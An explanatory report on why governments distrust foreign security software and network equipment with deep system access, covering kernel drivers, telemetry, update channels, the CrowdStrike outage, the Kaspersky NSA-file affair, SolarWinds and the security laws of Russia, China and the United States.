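# Distrust of foreign security software with deep system access, from Kaspersky to Huawei

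## What security software does and why it needs deep access

Security software finds and stops attacks on computers and networks. The oldest kind is antivirus, which searches files for malicious programs, or malware. Many organisations now also run endpoint detection and response, a broader product that records activity on each laptop and server and lets a defender intervene. Both need deep access, meaning permission to read, change or stop almost anything on a device or network.

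A customer who installs security software gives deep system access to the program and, in practice, to the vendor that makes and maintains it. The vendor's home government has legal or practical power over the vendor. A customer abroad is therefore trusting both the vendor and that government, and may have thought about only one of them. The stakes are highest in critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would do serious harm, such as power, water, telecoms, banking and health care.

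Most of the argument so far has been about two companies. Kaspersky is an antivirus company founded in Moscow in 1997, with customers all over the world. The United States ordered its products off federal networks in 2017 and banned their sale in 2024. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, China, is the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment. Several governments, Australia's among the first, have kept it out of their 5G networks.

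### One suspicious file

Suppose a clerk in a hospital's accounts office downloads what looks like an invoice but is really a program that encrypts the hospital's records so that criminals can demand a ransom. Security products differ in how they would deal with the file, but Sophos, a British company, and Microsoft have published enough detail to show how theirs would handle it. Watkiss's *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* describes Sophos's Windows product driver by driver. Microsoft's product, Defender antivirus, comes with Windows.

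The security product starts before the user logs in. Part of it is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory, starts and stops programs and controls the hardware. Software running in the kernel can reach everything on the machine, whereas ordinary programs, such as a browser, run in "user mode" and can reach files and hardware only through the kernel. Windows lets security vendors load a driver very early in start-up because some malware also loads before ordinary programs do, and whatever loads first can falsify what later programs read. If a security product started at the same time as the browser, malware might already have hidden the evidence of its presence.

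When the clerk double-clicks, the kernel notifies the driver. For some kinds of event, Sophos's driver suspends the activity until another part of the product, running in user mode, returns a decision. Other events go into a queue for later analysis. To suspend an activity, the driver needs permission to hold up any program, regardless of who started it. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, explained in an interview with the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive (Geller, 2026) that without this permission, software in user mode is notified of a new program only after it has started, so a short-lived program can do its damage and exit before anything intervenes.

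While the file is on hold, the product compares it with known malware and runs small machine-learning models that estimate whether an unfamiliar file is dangerous. To do this, the product needs to be able to read every file on the disk, including those of other users and programs, because attackers would put their malware in any folder that was exempt. It also needs an update channel, through which the vendor sends new code or threat data to installed products, because a list of known malware goes out of date quickly.

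When the local check is inconclusive, Defender sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, which often returns a verdict within milliseconds. Data that a product sends from the customer's systems to its vendor is called telemetry. Microsoft says that this payload is small and contains no personal data, and that details such as filenames are scrambled. But its own list of examples is fairly broad: file name and size, the web address the file came from, the program that launched it, the network addresses involved and the machine's geographical location. This step requires permission to send data outside the customer's systems. Without that permission, a product can use only what is stored on the machine, and a malware author can buy a copy of the product and keep altering a file until it passes the local check.

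If the description is not enough, the cloud service can request the file itself. By default, Defender uploads types of file that seldom hold personal data, such as programs, and prompts the user for consent before uploading a file that probably does. A customer can choose to send all samples or none, though Defender still sends the description of anything it detects. Microsoft's systems scan the sample and may also "detonate" it, or run it in isolation to observe what it does. The clerk's copy stays locked while this happens, for up to a minute according to Packt's *Block at first sight*. If a hospital turns off sample uploads, the verdict is based on the description alone.

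When a program is found to be malicious, the product blocks it and removes the file. If the program is already running, the product stops it and tries to undo its changes; one of Sophos's drivers is designed to catch the bulk encryption typical of ransomware. The product must therefore be able to stop any program and delete any file, even when an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password tries to disable it. Jeff Tang, an independent security consultant, told Geller that a product in user mode runs at the same level as the malware it is trying to stop, so either can shut down the other. Ransomware gangs already use tools built to disable security products. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists this resistance to tampering as one of the main reasons vendors use kernel drivers, along with a view of the whole system,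 the ability to start early, and speed.

Such a product handles much more than files. Another Sophos driver filters the machine's web traffic, including encrypted connections, and records which site names the machine looks up, both in local logs and in the company's cloud store. An investigator who arrives three weeks after a break-in needs that record, which would also be very useful to a spy.

Kaspersky's products work the same way. Its cloud service, Kaspersky Security Network, looks up the reputation of files and web addresses, and Kaspersky says the service also sends data about detected objects to its analysts. For one product, Kaspersky Scan Engine, the company lists the data sent during a reputation check as checksums of the files (short codes that identify them), version numbers and an identifier for the licence owner. None of this would be unusual for an American vendor. When the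 US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software, it cited the privileges the software has on a customer's machine, not its ability to catch viruses. *Kaspersky Ban Shows What Can Happen When Antivirus Goes Bad*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, observed that those privileges are not unique to Kaspersky. The reason for banning one vendor and keeping another therefore has to lie in who might direct the vendor, since deep access alone cannot be the reason.

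### What can come down the update channel

A 2024 accident involving the American company CrowdStrike showed how much power an update channel carries. CrowdStrike updates Falcon, its endpoint detection product, with new versions of the software and, between versions, with small data files that specify which patterns of behaviour the installed software should look for.

As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, a new type of detection rule introduced in February 2024 could test 21 pieces of information about an event, but the Falcon software on each machine supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the early rules accepted any value in the 21st place. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did test the 21st value, and Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, the error crashed all of Windows, not just Falcon.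 By Geller's account, more than 8 million machines crashed and failed to restart, including machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services.

Most importantly, the file contained no program code. CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Windows software through Microsoft's certification tests with the data files current at the time. The July file was released later, outside that process. A customer could therefore have examined the certified software carefully without examining the file that stopped its computers. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and lets customers choose where and when to install them. This helps with accidents, but a hospital that delays every update also delays its protection against the newest attacks.

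### Moving out of the kernel

The crash also led to a redesign that affects what "deep access" means. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of interfaces that let security products running in user mode monitor and block activity on the machine. As late as March, Geller had reported that customers might wait years for results. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the system's internal resources. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will adopt the platform. Those from Bitdefender and Sophos are due before the end of the year, and the other six, including CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender, are due in the first half of 2027.

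Apple had gone further some years earlier. According to Watkiss, Apple gave vendors new interfaces and a year's notice, then closed the macOS kernel to all of them, except on machines whose owners switch off several other protections. On Linux, Sophos gave up its own kernel driver for scanning files once the system offered a standard way to monitor file activity.

Security software therefore doesn't have to run in the kernel. It needs the kernel's information and the power to act on it, and an operating system can provide both to software running outside the kernel. Moving products out of the kernel improves reliability, since a faulty product should now crash without taking the system down, but it does much less for trust. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the new interfaces supply the same data that products would usually get from the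 kernel. A vendor that receives this data and can block programs still has the kind of deep access that worries governments.

Security vendors' kernel drivers are also likely to remain in use for now. Microsoft said in *Preparing for what's next* (2025) that it would keep supporting other firms' kernel drivers, and a CrowdStrike executive described the new platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. Microsoft's list of what the first release covers does not mention network traffic, for which Sophos has used two drivers of its own. Watkiss also warned that if every vendor relies on the same Microsoft interfaces, there will be fewer independent designs, and one weakness could affect them all.

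### Network equipment

Huawei's main business is network equipment, such as base stations and routers, which mobile operators buy to carry calls and data. Unlike security software, this equipment does not run inside a hospital's computers, for example, and cannot open or delete files there. But a whole city's traffic may pass through it, and even when that traffic is encrypted, the equipment handles information about which devices are communicating, when, and from roughly where. The service also stops if the equipment does.

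Makers of network equipment keep their access to it through maintenance. Modern network equipment is largely software, and its maker supplies fixes and new features for as long as the equipment is in use, often for many years. Operators may also let the maker's engineers connect remotely to diagnose faults. The maintenance contract therefore gives the maker an update channel, which raises the same difficulty as the CrowdStrike file. Three years after signing the contract, an operator will be running somewhat different software from what it inspected.

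An organisation that loses confidence in its antivirus can usually replace it in days or weeks, but replacing a national radio network is much harder because crews have to visit thousands of masts while keeping the phones working. A government deciding on network equipment therefore has to judge how a supplier and its home government will behave a decade from now.

### Defensive AI and the states that might be offered it

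Defensive AI is AI used to find and fix software flaws or to detect and stop attacks. Microsoft searches the Windows code for flaws with a system that combines several AI models, some of them from other companies. It also sells Perception, which works on customers' systems and has been generally available since 17 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), one group of Perception's AI agents simulates attacks, another detects them and a third repairs the damage. Microsoft says that its monthly update for November fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March.

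These uses need very different levels of access. An AI that searches a copy of some code and reports what it finds might never touch a live system. One that repairs a hospital's network during an attack needs most of the access that the antivirus on the clerk's computer had, and it exercises more judgement in using that access.

Few countries, called frontier powers here, have companies that can build the most capable AI models. Recipient states are those that are offered, or use, another country's protective technology. Governments' treatment of Kaspersky and Huawei raises the question of whether recipient states would let a frontier power's defensive AI into their power grids, banks and hospitals. Refusing also carries a risk, because attackers can use AI to find flaws, and a state that refuses the best defence still has to face them.

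An offer of defensive AI is harder to accept if the frontier power asks the recipient to promise not to develop frontier AI at all, as part of an agreement to limit how many states build it. A customer who falls out with an antivirus vendor can switch to a competitor, but a state that had made this promise could not build its own replacement and might find no other supplier. If the vendor or its home government cut off the product or service, the state would be left without its defences and years away from being able to make new ones.

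## How a vendor's access can be used to spy, sabotage or withhold protection

A vendor that turned against its customers, or was forced to by its home government, could copy their files, tell attackers which of their machines are vulnerable, send harmful code through the update channel, or hold back protection. Vendors clearly have the means to do these things, but it is much harder to establish whether any vendor has done them on purpose, because the best-known incidents are mostly accidents or break-ins by outsiders who took over a vendor's systems.

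### Spying

The Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), launched in 2008, collects telemetry in stages. When a program on a customer's machine looks suspicious, the antivirus sends KSN the program's name, its checksum and a list of what it is trying to do. An automatic system called Astraea rates the danger. According to a Kaspersky white paper, the data goes to human analysts if Astraea can't reach a verdict. If the analysts want to see the file itself, they write a rule to fetch it.

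Antivirus companies call their detection rules signatures. An ordinary signature might contain a file's checksum or a snippet of known malware, and when a file matches, the product removes it and usually alerts the user. *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (The Intercept, 2017) described a variant called a silent signature, which is almost identical except that the user gets no alert and the vendor gets a copy of the file. Vendors use silent signatures to check new rules for false alarms, or to look for the rest of an attack when they have found only one piece. Symantec, an American company, used them too, and customers agree to the practice in the terms of service.

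Those terms can be very broad. Kaspersky's 2018 terms for one business product allow KSN to receive files that an intruder might exploit, parts of the computer's memory, network traffic and suspicious emails. KSN may also receive files that the product already trusts, to help avoid false alarms. Joining KSN is voluntary, and customers can leave at any time. The terms restrict collection to security purposes, but the software could collect anything. A former American intelligence analyst told The Intercept that this was "a moral limitation, not a technical one".

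In 2012 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, told its hackers not to plant new spying tools on machines with recent Kaspersky products because of Kaspersky's cloud service, KSN. The instruction was among the documents Edward Snowden leaked.

In Objective-See's *All Your Docs Are Belong To Us*, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that small changes could make the same system search for secret documents. He used the Mac version of Kaspersky's antivirus, which scans documents when the user saves them, and adapted a rule for detecting documents that exploit an old flaw in Microsoft's software. The rule checks that a file is in rich text format and at least 23,808 bytes long, then searches for a few strings of text. Wardle overwrote the search text in the computer's memory with "TS/SCI", a marking on some American top secret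 documents, and added the same marking to a copy of *Winnie the Pooh*. The antivirus flagged the book as malware and quarantined it. After he made a few more changes to the rule, the antivirus caught short documents too.

Wardle demonstrated a capability but stressed that he was not accusing Kaspersky of having used it. He had full control of the computer, and he tested the search but not the upload, because he had disconnected the computer from the network to keep anything from reaching Kaspersky. But he never altered the antivirus engine, and a vendor wouldn't need to either, because it could send out a new rule, as it does every day.

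### The NSA developer's home computer

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's antivirus to steal secrets from the home computer of an NSA contractor, whom later reports described as an employee. He was almost certainly Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the agency's hacking unit who took secret material home for nearly five years, until March 2015. SiliconANGLE's *Former NSA employee gets 5+ years in jail* (2018) mentions the allegation that Russian agents obtained the material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, which announced his 66-month sentence, does not mention Kaspersky.

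American officials spoke to reporters anonymously, and some argued that nobody could have adapted Kaspersky's software for spying without the company's knowledge, according to the Benton Institute's summary of press coverage, *Russia Has Turned Kaspersky Software Into Tool for Spying*.

The Israeli version also came from anonymous sources, who had been briefed on an Israeli break-in at Kaspersky. The New York Times revealed the break-in in an article that the Anchorage Daily News republished as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017). Israeli intelligence entered Kaspersky's corporate network in 2014, planted several back doors, and stole passwords, emails and screenshots. The Israelis also watched what they took to be Russian government hackers at work and passed the evidence to the NSA. Kaspersky did not notice the intrusion until mid-2015, when an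 engineer was testing a new detection tool. A Washington Post article, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), added that the Israelis had found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network. The NSA then investigated and concluded that the Russian government had the tools too.

Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* offers a more ordinary explanation. In 2014 the company was tracking the Equation Group, its name for a hacking team that most researchers identify with the NSA. That September, its antivirus repeatedly flagged Equation malware on one computer in the Baltimore area, where Pho lived, and automatically uploaded a compressed archive of files. An analyst opened the archive and found malware, what appeared to be the malware's source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst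 told Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, who ordered staff to delete the archive, and the company kept only the malware.

| | American officials | Israeli intelligence, as relayed to reporters | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2015 | Intrusion began in 2014; tools seen in 2015 | September to November 2014 |
| Search terms | "Top secret" and code names of US programmes | Code names of US programmes | Traces of Equation malware |
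| Who was searching | The Russian government, by some accounts with the company's help | Russian government hackers | Kaspersky's own analysts |
| How Russia got the files | Through Kaspersky's software | Through Kaspersky's access | No sign that they left the company |
| Evidence published | None | None | Lists of detections, but not the files |

Whether a vendor's search is antivirus work or spying depends mostly on the search terms. Malware authors often leave code names in their programs, and analysts put those names into detection rules because they seldom appear in harmless files. Searching for "STRAITACID", a code name found in Equation malware, would be normal antivirus work, but searching for "top secret" would not. Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, told The Intercept that a company looking for classification markings would be "conducting foreign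 intelligence".

Kaspersky checked its rules and reported that none had ever targeted such markings. It did find a 2015 rule that included the word "secret" and its Georgian equivalent. An analyst had written the rule to catch malware that steals files with those words in their names, and the company suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen could have misunderstood its purpose. This is possible, but it is a guess about what the Israelis saw. Nobody has published their screenshots, which might settle the question.

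Experts also disagreed about whether the company took part. Tait thought an espionage rule would be a reckless business decision, since antivirus companies regularly take apart each other's rules. Dave Aitel, a former NSA analyst, called the innocent explanation "ridiculous" and suspected that someone inside Kaspersky was searching on behalf of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. He replied to Tait that Kaspersky could send the rule to a handful of customers, so that no competitor would see it.

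Aitel's reply is good, whatever happened in 2014. Kaspersky's main assurances are that a second team reviews each rule and that outsiders would have noticed a bad one. But the review protects against a single rogue employee, not against an order from the company's leadership, and outsiders can't study a rule they never receive.

The files could have reached Russia through an agent inside Kaspersky who copied them, or through Russian hackers who broke in as the Israelis did. In its early findings, covered in Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017), Kaspersky reported no intruder besides the one it had already disclosed. In a summary it gave to The Intercept for *NSA Worker's Software Piracy May Have Exposed Him to Russian Spies* (2017), the company insisted that it had never passed the files to anyone.

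Kaspersky instead pointed to other malware on the computer. On 4 October 2014 the user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a back door that criminals could buy on Russian forums. He must have switched off the antivirus to do it. Over two months the antivirus also raised 121 kinds of alert unrelated to Equation. Kaspersky has an obvious interest in blaming other malware, and some of the alerts were for hacking tools that a man in Pho's job might have kept on purpose. But the files could have leaked from such a machine without Kaspersky's involvement.

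Jake Williams, another former NSA analyst, told the Associated Press that the company's account sounded plausible, because it was trying to sell to the US government at the time and would not have wanted classified documents on its network (*Kaspersky*, 2017). He also called it "absolutely wild" that an NSA worker might have taken such software home. Pho's guilty plea later confirmed that a worker had done so.

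Even if Kaspersky's account is entirely true, its software copied what looked like secret American source code and documents to a Russian company, and nobody had to intend it. After that, the only safeguard was Eugene Kaspersky's decision to delete the archive, and no outsider can verify that it was deleted.

### Target mapping

A vendor could help attackers by telling them which of its customers' computers are vulnerable, without planting code or copying documents. A security product needs information about what is on a computer to protect it. Under the 2018 terms, KSN receives the names and versions of installed programs, the updates applied to them, the known vulnerabilities that the antivirus has found, and an identifier unique to the machine. By combining this data across all its customers in a country, a vendor could see which computers have which weaknesses.

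Suppose someone discovers a flaw in one version of a program that power companies use. An antivirus vendor could look up which of its customers run that version and give the list to its government's hackers, who would break in through the flaw. Without the vendor's records, attackers would have to probe networks for that version, which defenders may notice, and could not easily see machines behind a firewall. Because the antivirus would have done nothing unusual, an investigator would have little reason to suspect it.

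The U.S. Department of Commerce, in its *Final Determination* (2024), cited this possibility when it rejected Kaspersky's assurances about malicious code, since the company would not have to insert any. It added that a company scanning for viruses worldwide is well placed to discover new flaws before they become public. Such a company could therefore supply both the flaw and a list of the machines that have it.

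No public case exists of a vendor using its access to spy, sabotage or withhold protection. The closest thing is an allegation in *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), a one-page summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It claims that former Russian intelligence officers at Kaspersky pass data identifying the company's clients to serving officers, but gives no example or evidence.

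The Intercept reported that the NSA and GCHQ had studied Kaspersky's software since at least 2008, looking for ways to track its users and get into networks. The absence of a known case is not very reassuring, because a vendor that hands over a list leaves no trace on its customers' machines.

### Sabotage through the update channel

A security product normally checks an update's digital signature (proof of who sent it, unrelated to the signatures that detect malware) and then installs it, often without asking anyone. This check blocks fake updates from outsiders but not harmful updates from the vendor itself.

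Kaspersky demonstrated this power in September 2024. The US ban was about to stop it from updating American customers' software, so it had agreed to transfer about a million of those customers to Pango Group, the American seller of an antivirus called UltraAV. On 19 September Kaspersky sent an update that removed its own product from customers' Windows computers and installed UltraAV instead. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* quotes people who turned on their computers to find a program they had never heard of. Some complained that it came back after they removed it.

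Kaspersky had begun to email customers two weeks earlier, promising further instructions that apparently never arrived. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* cites a claim on UltraAV's website that customers were also notified in the app, but SecurityWeek reported that no notification appeared on their computers before the switch. Both companies said they wanted to avoid leaving anyone unprotected, which seems reasonable. But Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, told Kaspersky's users, "They had total control of your machine."

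The vendor behind the UltraAV switch acted deliberately and without clear consent, but not maliciously. Outsiders have used the same kind of access maliciously. In the best-known case, hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors the networks of large organisations. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They got into the system that turns SolarWinds' source code into finished software. When SolarWinds started building a new version of Orion, their malware swapped in an altered file, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds digitally signed the compromised version and sent it to customers in the spring of 2020.

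Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version. The malware sent the hackers the name of each victim's network, and they chose which to pursue further. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those they pursued. The hackers went unnoticed until December, when FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered the malware. As far as anyone knows, they only spied, but they could have used the same access to wipe disks.

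Security vendors are vulnerable in the same way as SolarWinds, which did not sell antivirus. SecurityWeek has reported that hackers took over a MicroWorld Technologies update server and sent a malicious file to users of the company's eScan antivirus. Attackers can also exploit a flaw in a security product without compromising its vendor. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece cites a Google review that found more such attacks on business security products in 2023. A customer that chooses a vendor from a friendly country is still exposed to both kinds of attack.

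The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 gives some idea of how much damage a malicious update could do. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the large American companies in the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must have been higher.

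Deliberate sabotage could be much worse than the CrowdStrike accident. CrowdStrike told its customers how to recover, and staff could usually repair a machine by deleting one file. A saboteur could erase the disks, choose a day when hospitals or power companies were already under strain, and spare the computers in its own country. But a vendor could probably do this only once, since nobody would trust it again, so its home government would have good reason to save the option for a war. Many years of faultless updates are therefore weak evidence that a vendor is safe.

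### Withheld updates and cut-off

A vendor can also do harm by withholding protection. It could leave out the detection rule for its own government's malware, or send the rule to certain customers a month late. The product would appear to work normally, and a customer could not tell whether the vendor had suppressed a rule or had not written it yet. The Commerce Department concluded that Kaspersky's proposed safeguards did not address this risk.

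Vendors sometimes delay a detection rule for legitimate reasons. The former analyst who spoke to The Intercept claimed that Kaspersky tracked the Equation Group with silent signatures for about a year before it switched to ordinary ones. If so, some customers had NSA malware on their computers that year, and Kaspersky at least suspected it but did not alert them. The delay helped Kaspersky uncover far more of the operation, which it made public in 2015. But customers would have seen the same thing if the company had kept quiet to please a government.

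A cut-off is easier to see. From 29 September 2024, the United States barred Kaspersky from sending updates to American customers or running KSN for them. Any copy still installed after that date could keep scanning files, but its rules would become more outdated each day. The customers' own government ordered this cut-off and gave them about three months to find a replacement.

A vendor or its home government can do the same thing to customers abroad, with less notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American firewall maker Fortinet stopped sales and support in Russia. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that AI users face this risk too. Deliberate cut-offs are well documented publicly because the companies and governments responsible usually announce them.

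### Public evidence of deliberate misuse

The other harms depend on secrecy, and there is little public evidence that a security vendor has deliberately inflicted them. The case against Kaspersky rests mostly on statements by officials, many of them anonymous. Nobody has published the detection rule that the Russian hackers supposedly used, or a log of one of their searches. In 2017 the US National Intelligence Council gave NATO allies a classified report that, according to the Los Angeles Times, concluded that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. The FSB could have had such access without the company's help.

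In October 2017, just after the story of the Israeli break-in came out, Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, said it had no evidence of misconduct by Kaspersky and no plans to warn against its products (DW, *Germany*, 2017). In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it issued a warning (Reuters, *Germany issues hacking warning for users of Russian anti-virus software Kaspersky*, 2022). The BSI argued that Russian agents could force Kaspersky to attack foreign systems, or could use the company's technology without its knowledge.

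The scarcity of public evidence against Kaspersky does not clear it. Publishing the Israeli screenshots, for instance, might have revealed how Israel got them, and a vendor could delete an incriminating rule after using it. In at least one case, proof of a vendor's deliberate misuse took decades to emerge. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. In 2020, journalists revealed the agencies' internal histories of the operation.

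## How a home government can reach its vendors

A home government can order a vendor to help it, secretly own or pay the vendor, or break into the vendor's systems. The public case against Kaspersky and Huawei has rested mainly on laws that let their home governments give such orders, because anyone can read those laws. But the best-documented examples are of secret ownership and break-ins, and American agencies took part in both.

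### Russian law and the Maggs report

Article 15 of Russia's 1995 law on the FSB obliges companies of every kind to assist the FSB in its duties, according to the Venice Commission's English text, *Federal Law on Federal Security Service* (2012). Those duties, listed in Article 12, include obtaining intelligence that strengthens Russia's security or its economic, scientific and defence capacity. An order to help spy on a foreign customer could therefore fall within the law, though the law does not specify what "assist" includes. Communications companies must also install whatever extra hardware and software the FSB requests. The FSB can place its own officers inside a company, but only if the head of the company agrees.

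In December 2017 Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, reported to the US Department of Homeland Security on how Russian law applied to Kaspersky. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, quotes his main conclusions. Maggs classed Kaspersky as an "organizer of dissemination of information on the Internet", so it had to store records of communications in Russia and give them to the FSB. From July 2018 this requirement would also cover the content of the communications. He also thought the company had to install equipment that would let the FSB monitor traffic between its Russian computers and its customers.

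Kaspersky commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a Swedish professor who had practised and studied Russian law for decades. Hober argued in *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* that Kaspersky is neither a communications company nor an "organizer" because it does not carry messages between internet users. He added that Russia's law on investigations mentions obtaining computer data but does not require private companies to install anything. These objections seem fairly strong, since an antivirus that uploads suspicious files is not much like a messaging service.

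However, Hober accepted that Article 15 obliges private companies to assist the FSB when asked, within the limits of the law. Kaspersky misstated this point, the most important in the dispute, when it summarised his findings. It announced that the FSB may ask it to cooperate but that it is "not obliged to do so". If Hober's other findings are right, the FSB has no automatic right to a permanent tap on Kaspersky's traffic, but it can still demand help. It might not need the company's help to tap that traffic. Maggs noted that Kaspersky had not denied that its data crosses Russian telecoms networks, where the FSB can intercept it.

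Hober also stressed that the FSB's requests must be lawful and that courts and prosecutors supervise the agency. The FSB law requires a judge's approval for counter-intelligence measures that restrict citizens' constitutional rights, though in urgent cases the FSB can act first and get approval within 48 hours. But a foreign customer would gain little from a rule about the rights of citizens, and the courts have been a weak check even for Russians. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the editor-in-chief of a publishing company challenged the interception of mobile phone calls. The court found that Russian judges could not see material about informers or police tactics, and that nobody had told them to check for reasonable suspicion. The FSB had direct access to all users' calls and did not have to show the phone company a warrant. The law also prohibited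 logging the interceptions, so a supervisor could not discover an illegal one. The ruling was unanimous, but Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022.

The messaging service Telegram refused the FSB's demand for keys to decrypt users' messages. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia*, a Moscow court fined the company in December 2017, and another ordered the app blocked the following April. Telegram could survive this because its leadership and most of its users were outside Russia. Kaspersky's founder, its headquarters and many of its engineers are in Moscow, so it would have much more to lose by refusing.

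If a company gave in to its government, its customers might never find out. The Moscow Times' *Russia Orders Messaging Apps To Hide Cooperation With Law Enforcement* (2018) reports a decree that forbids messaging services to disclose their cooperation with law enforcement. Even if no similar rule covers antivirus companies, a vendor in Moscow would have little reason to tell foreigners about an FSB request.

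### Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law

China's 2017 law is shorter and broader. Article 7 requires "all organizations and citizens" to support intelligence work and to keep secret whatever they know about it. An earlier draft listed the types of organizations it covered, such as companies and political parties, but the final version uses only the word "organizations".

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 7 reaches abroad. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that it could. China's Cyber Security Law is limited to Chinese territory, but Article 7 has no such limit, so it could cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries and Chinese citizens who work overseas. Even if it didn't, intelligence officers could approach the parent company in China, which could instruct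 its subsidiary or replace the subsidiary's managers. A Western company's Chinese subsidiary must also obey, but it has no power over its parent. The firm worked from an English translation and the principles of international law, and gave no opinion on how Chinese courts would read the text.

Huawei obtained an opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, that no law empowers the authorities to force the company to put back doors in its equipment. According to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, the British firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but noted that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Other lawyers replied that the law was untested on this point. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes a rule that treats refusing to help with counter-espionage as intent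 to obstruct it.

Even if Huawei is right that the statute never mentions back doors, that only helps a foreign customer if the company could refuse an order and win, and no Chinese company is known to have done so. In January 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had never required companies to supply data held abroad in violation of local laws, and never would. Chander (2026) suggests in *The National Security Internet* that China could write this into law, which would give customers more assurance than a spokesman's promise.

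Since September 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. This requirement doesn't depend on Article 7, and it means the government can know about a flaw before customers have a fix.

### Section 702 and the CLOUD Act

The main American equivalent is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024 and which is due to expire in April 2026 unless renewed again. It lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence target non-Americans outside the United States. The government then orders a service provider to hand over the targets' communications or help collect them. The 2024 renewal widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A security vendor's cloud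 service could well qualify.

A special court, which mostly sits in secret, reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling the data about once a year. It doesn't approve individual targets, of which there were more than 200,000 in 2023. A provider must keep its help secret but can challenge an order before the court. Yahoo challenged one in 2007 under an earlier version of the law and lost, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public didn't learn for years that the company was Yahoo.

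The CLOUD Act of 2018, which applies to criminal investigations, requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. A French hospital's data is therefore covered even if an American company stores it in Paris. Prosecutors need a judge's warrant for the contents of messages and files. The company can contest the warrant in an ordinary court and can usually tell the customer about it unless a judge forbids it.

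| | Russia's FSB law | China's Article 7 | US Section 702 | US CLOUD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must help | Any company in Russia | All organisations and citizens, possibly including foreign subsidiaries | Communications and computing providers | Communications and computing providers |
| Purpose | Any FSB duty, including intelligence | "State intelligence work" | Intelligence on foreigners abroad | Criminal investigations |
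| Court review | Limited, and weak in practice | Article 7 mentions none | Court approves rules, not targets | Judge's warrant for contents |
| Secrecy | Messaging services may not disclose help | Helpers must keep it secret | Providers must keep it secret | Depends on a judge's order |
| Refusal | Telegram refused and was fined and blocked | No known successful refusal | Challenge in a special court | Challenge in an ordinary court |

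The American laws are narrower because they are mainly about obtaining data. Neither has a provision about sending a customer a harmful update. In 2016 the FBI used a much older law to try to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused publicly and went to court. The FBI dropped the case when it found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to write such software. A Russian or Chinese company is unlikely to fight its country's security services so openly.

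### Crypto AG

A government that secretly owns a vendor doesn't need a law to compel it, as in the case of Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of encryption machines. *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), by Greg Miller of the Washington Post, is an account of the case based on internal CIA and German histories that he examined with journalists from the German broadcaster ZDF.

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Russian-born Swede whose portable cipher machine the US Army had used in the Second World War. He set up the company in Switzerland in 1952. By then he had a private understanding with his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, that he would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved of and weaker ones to the rest. The CIA later paid Hagelin to keep to this, and by 1967 the NSA was designing the inner workings of a new electronic model.

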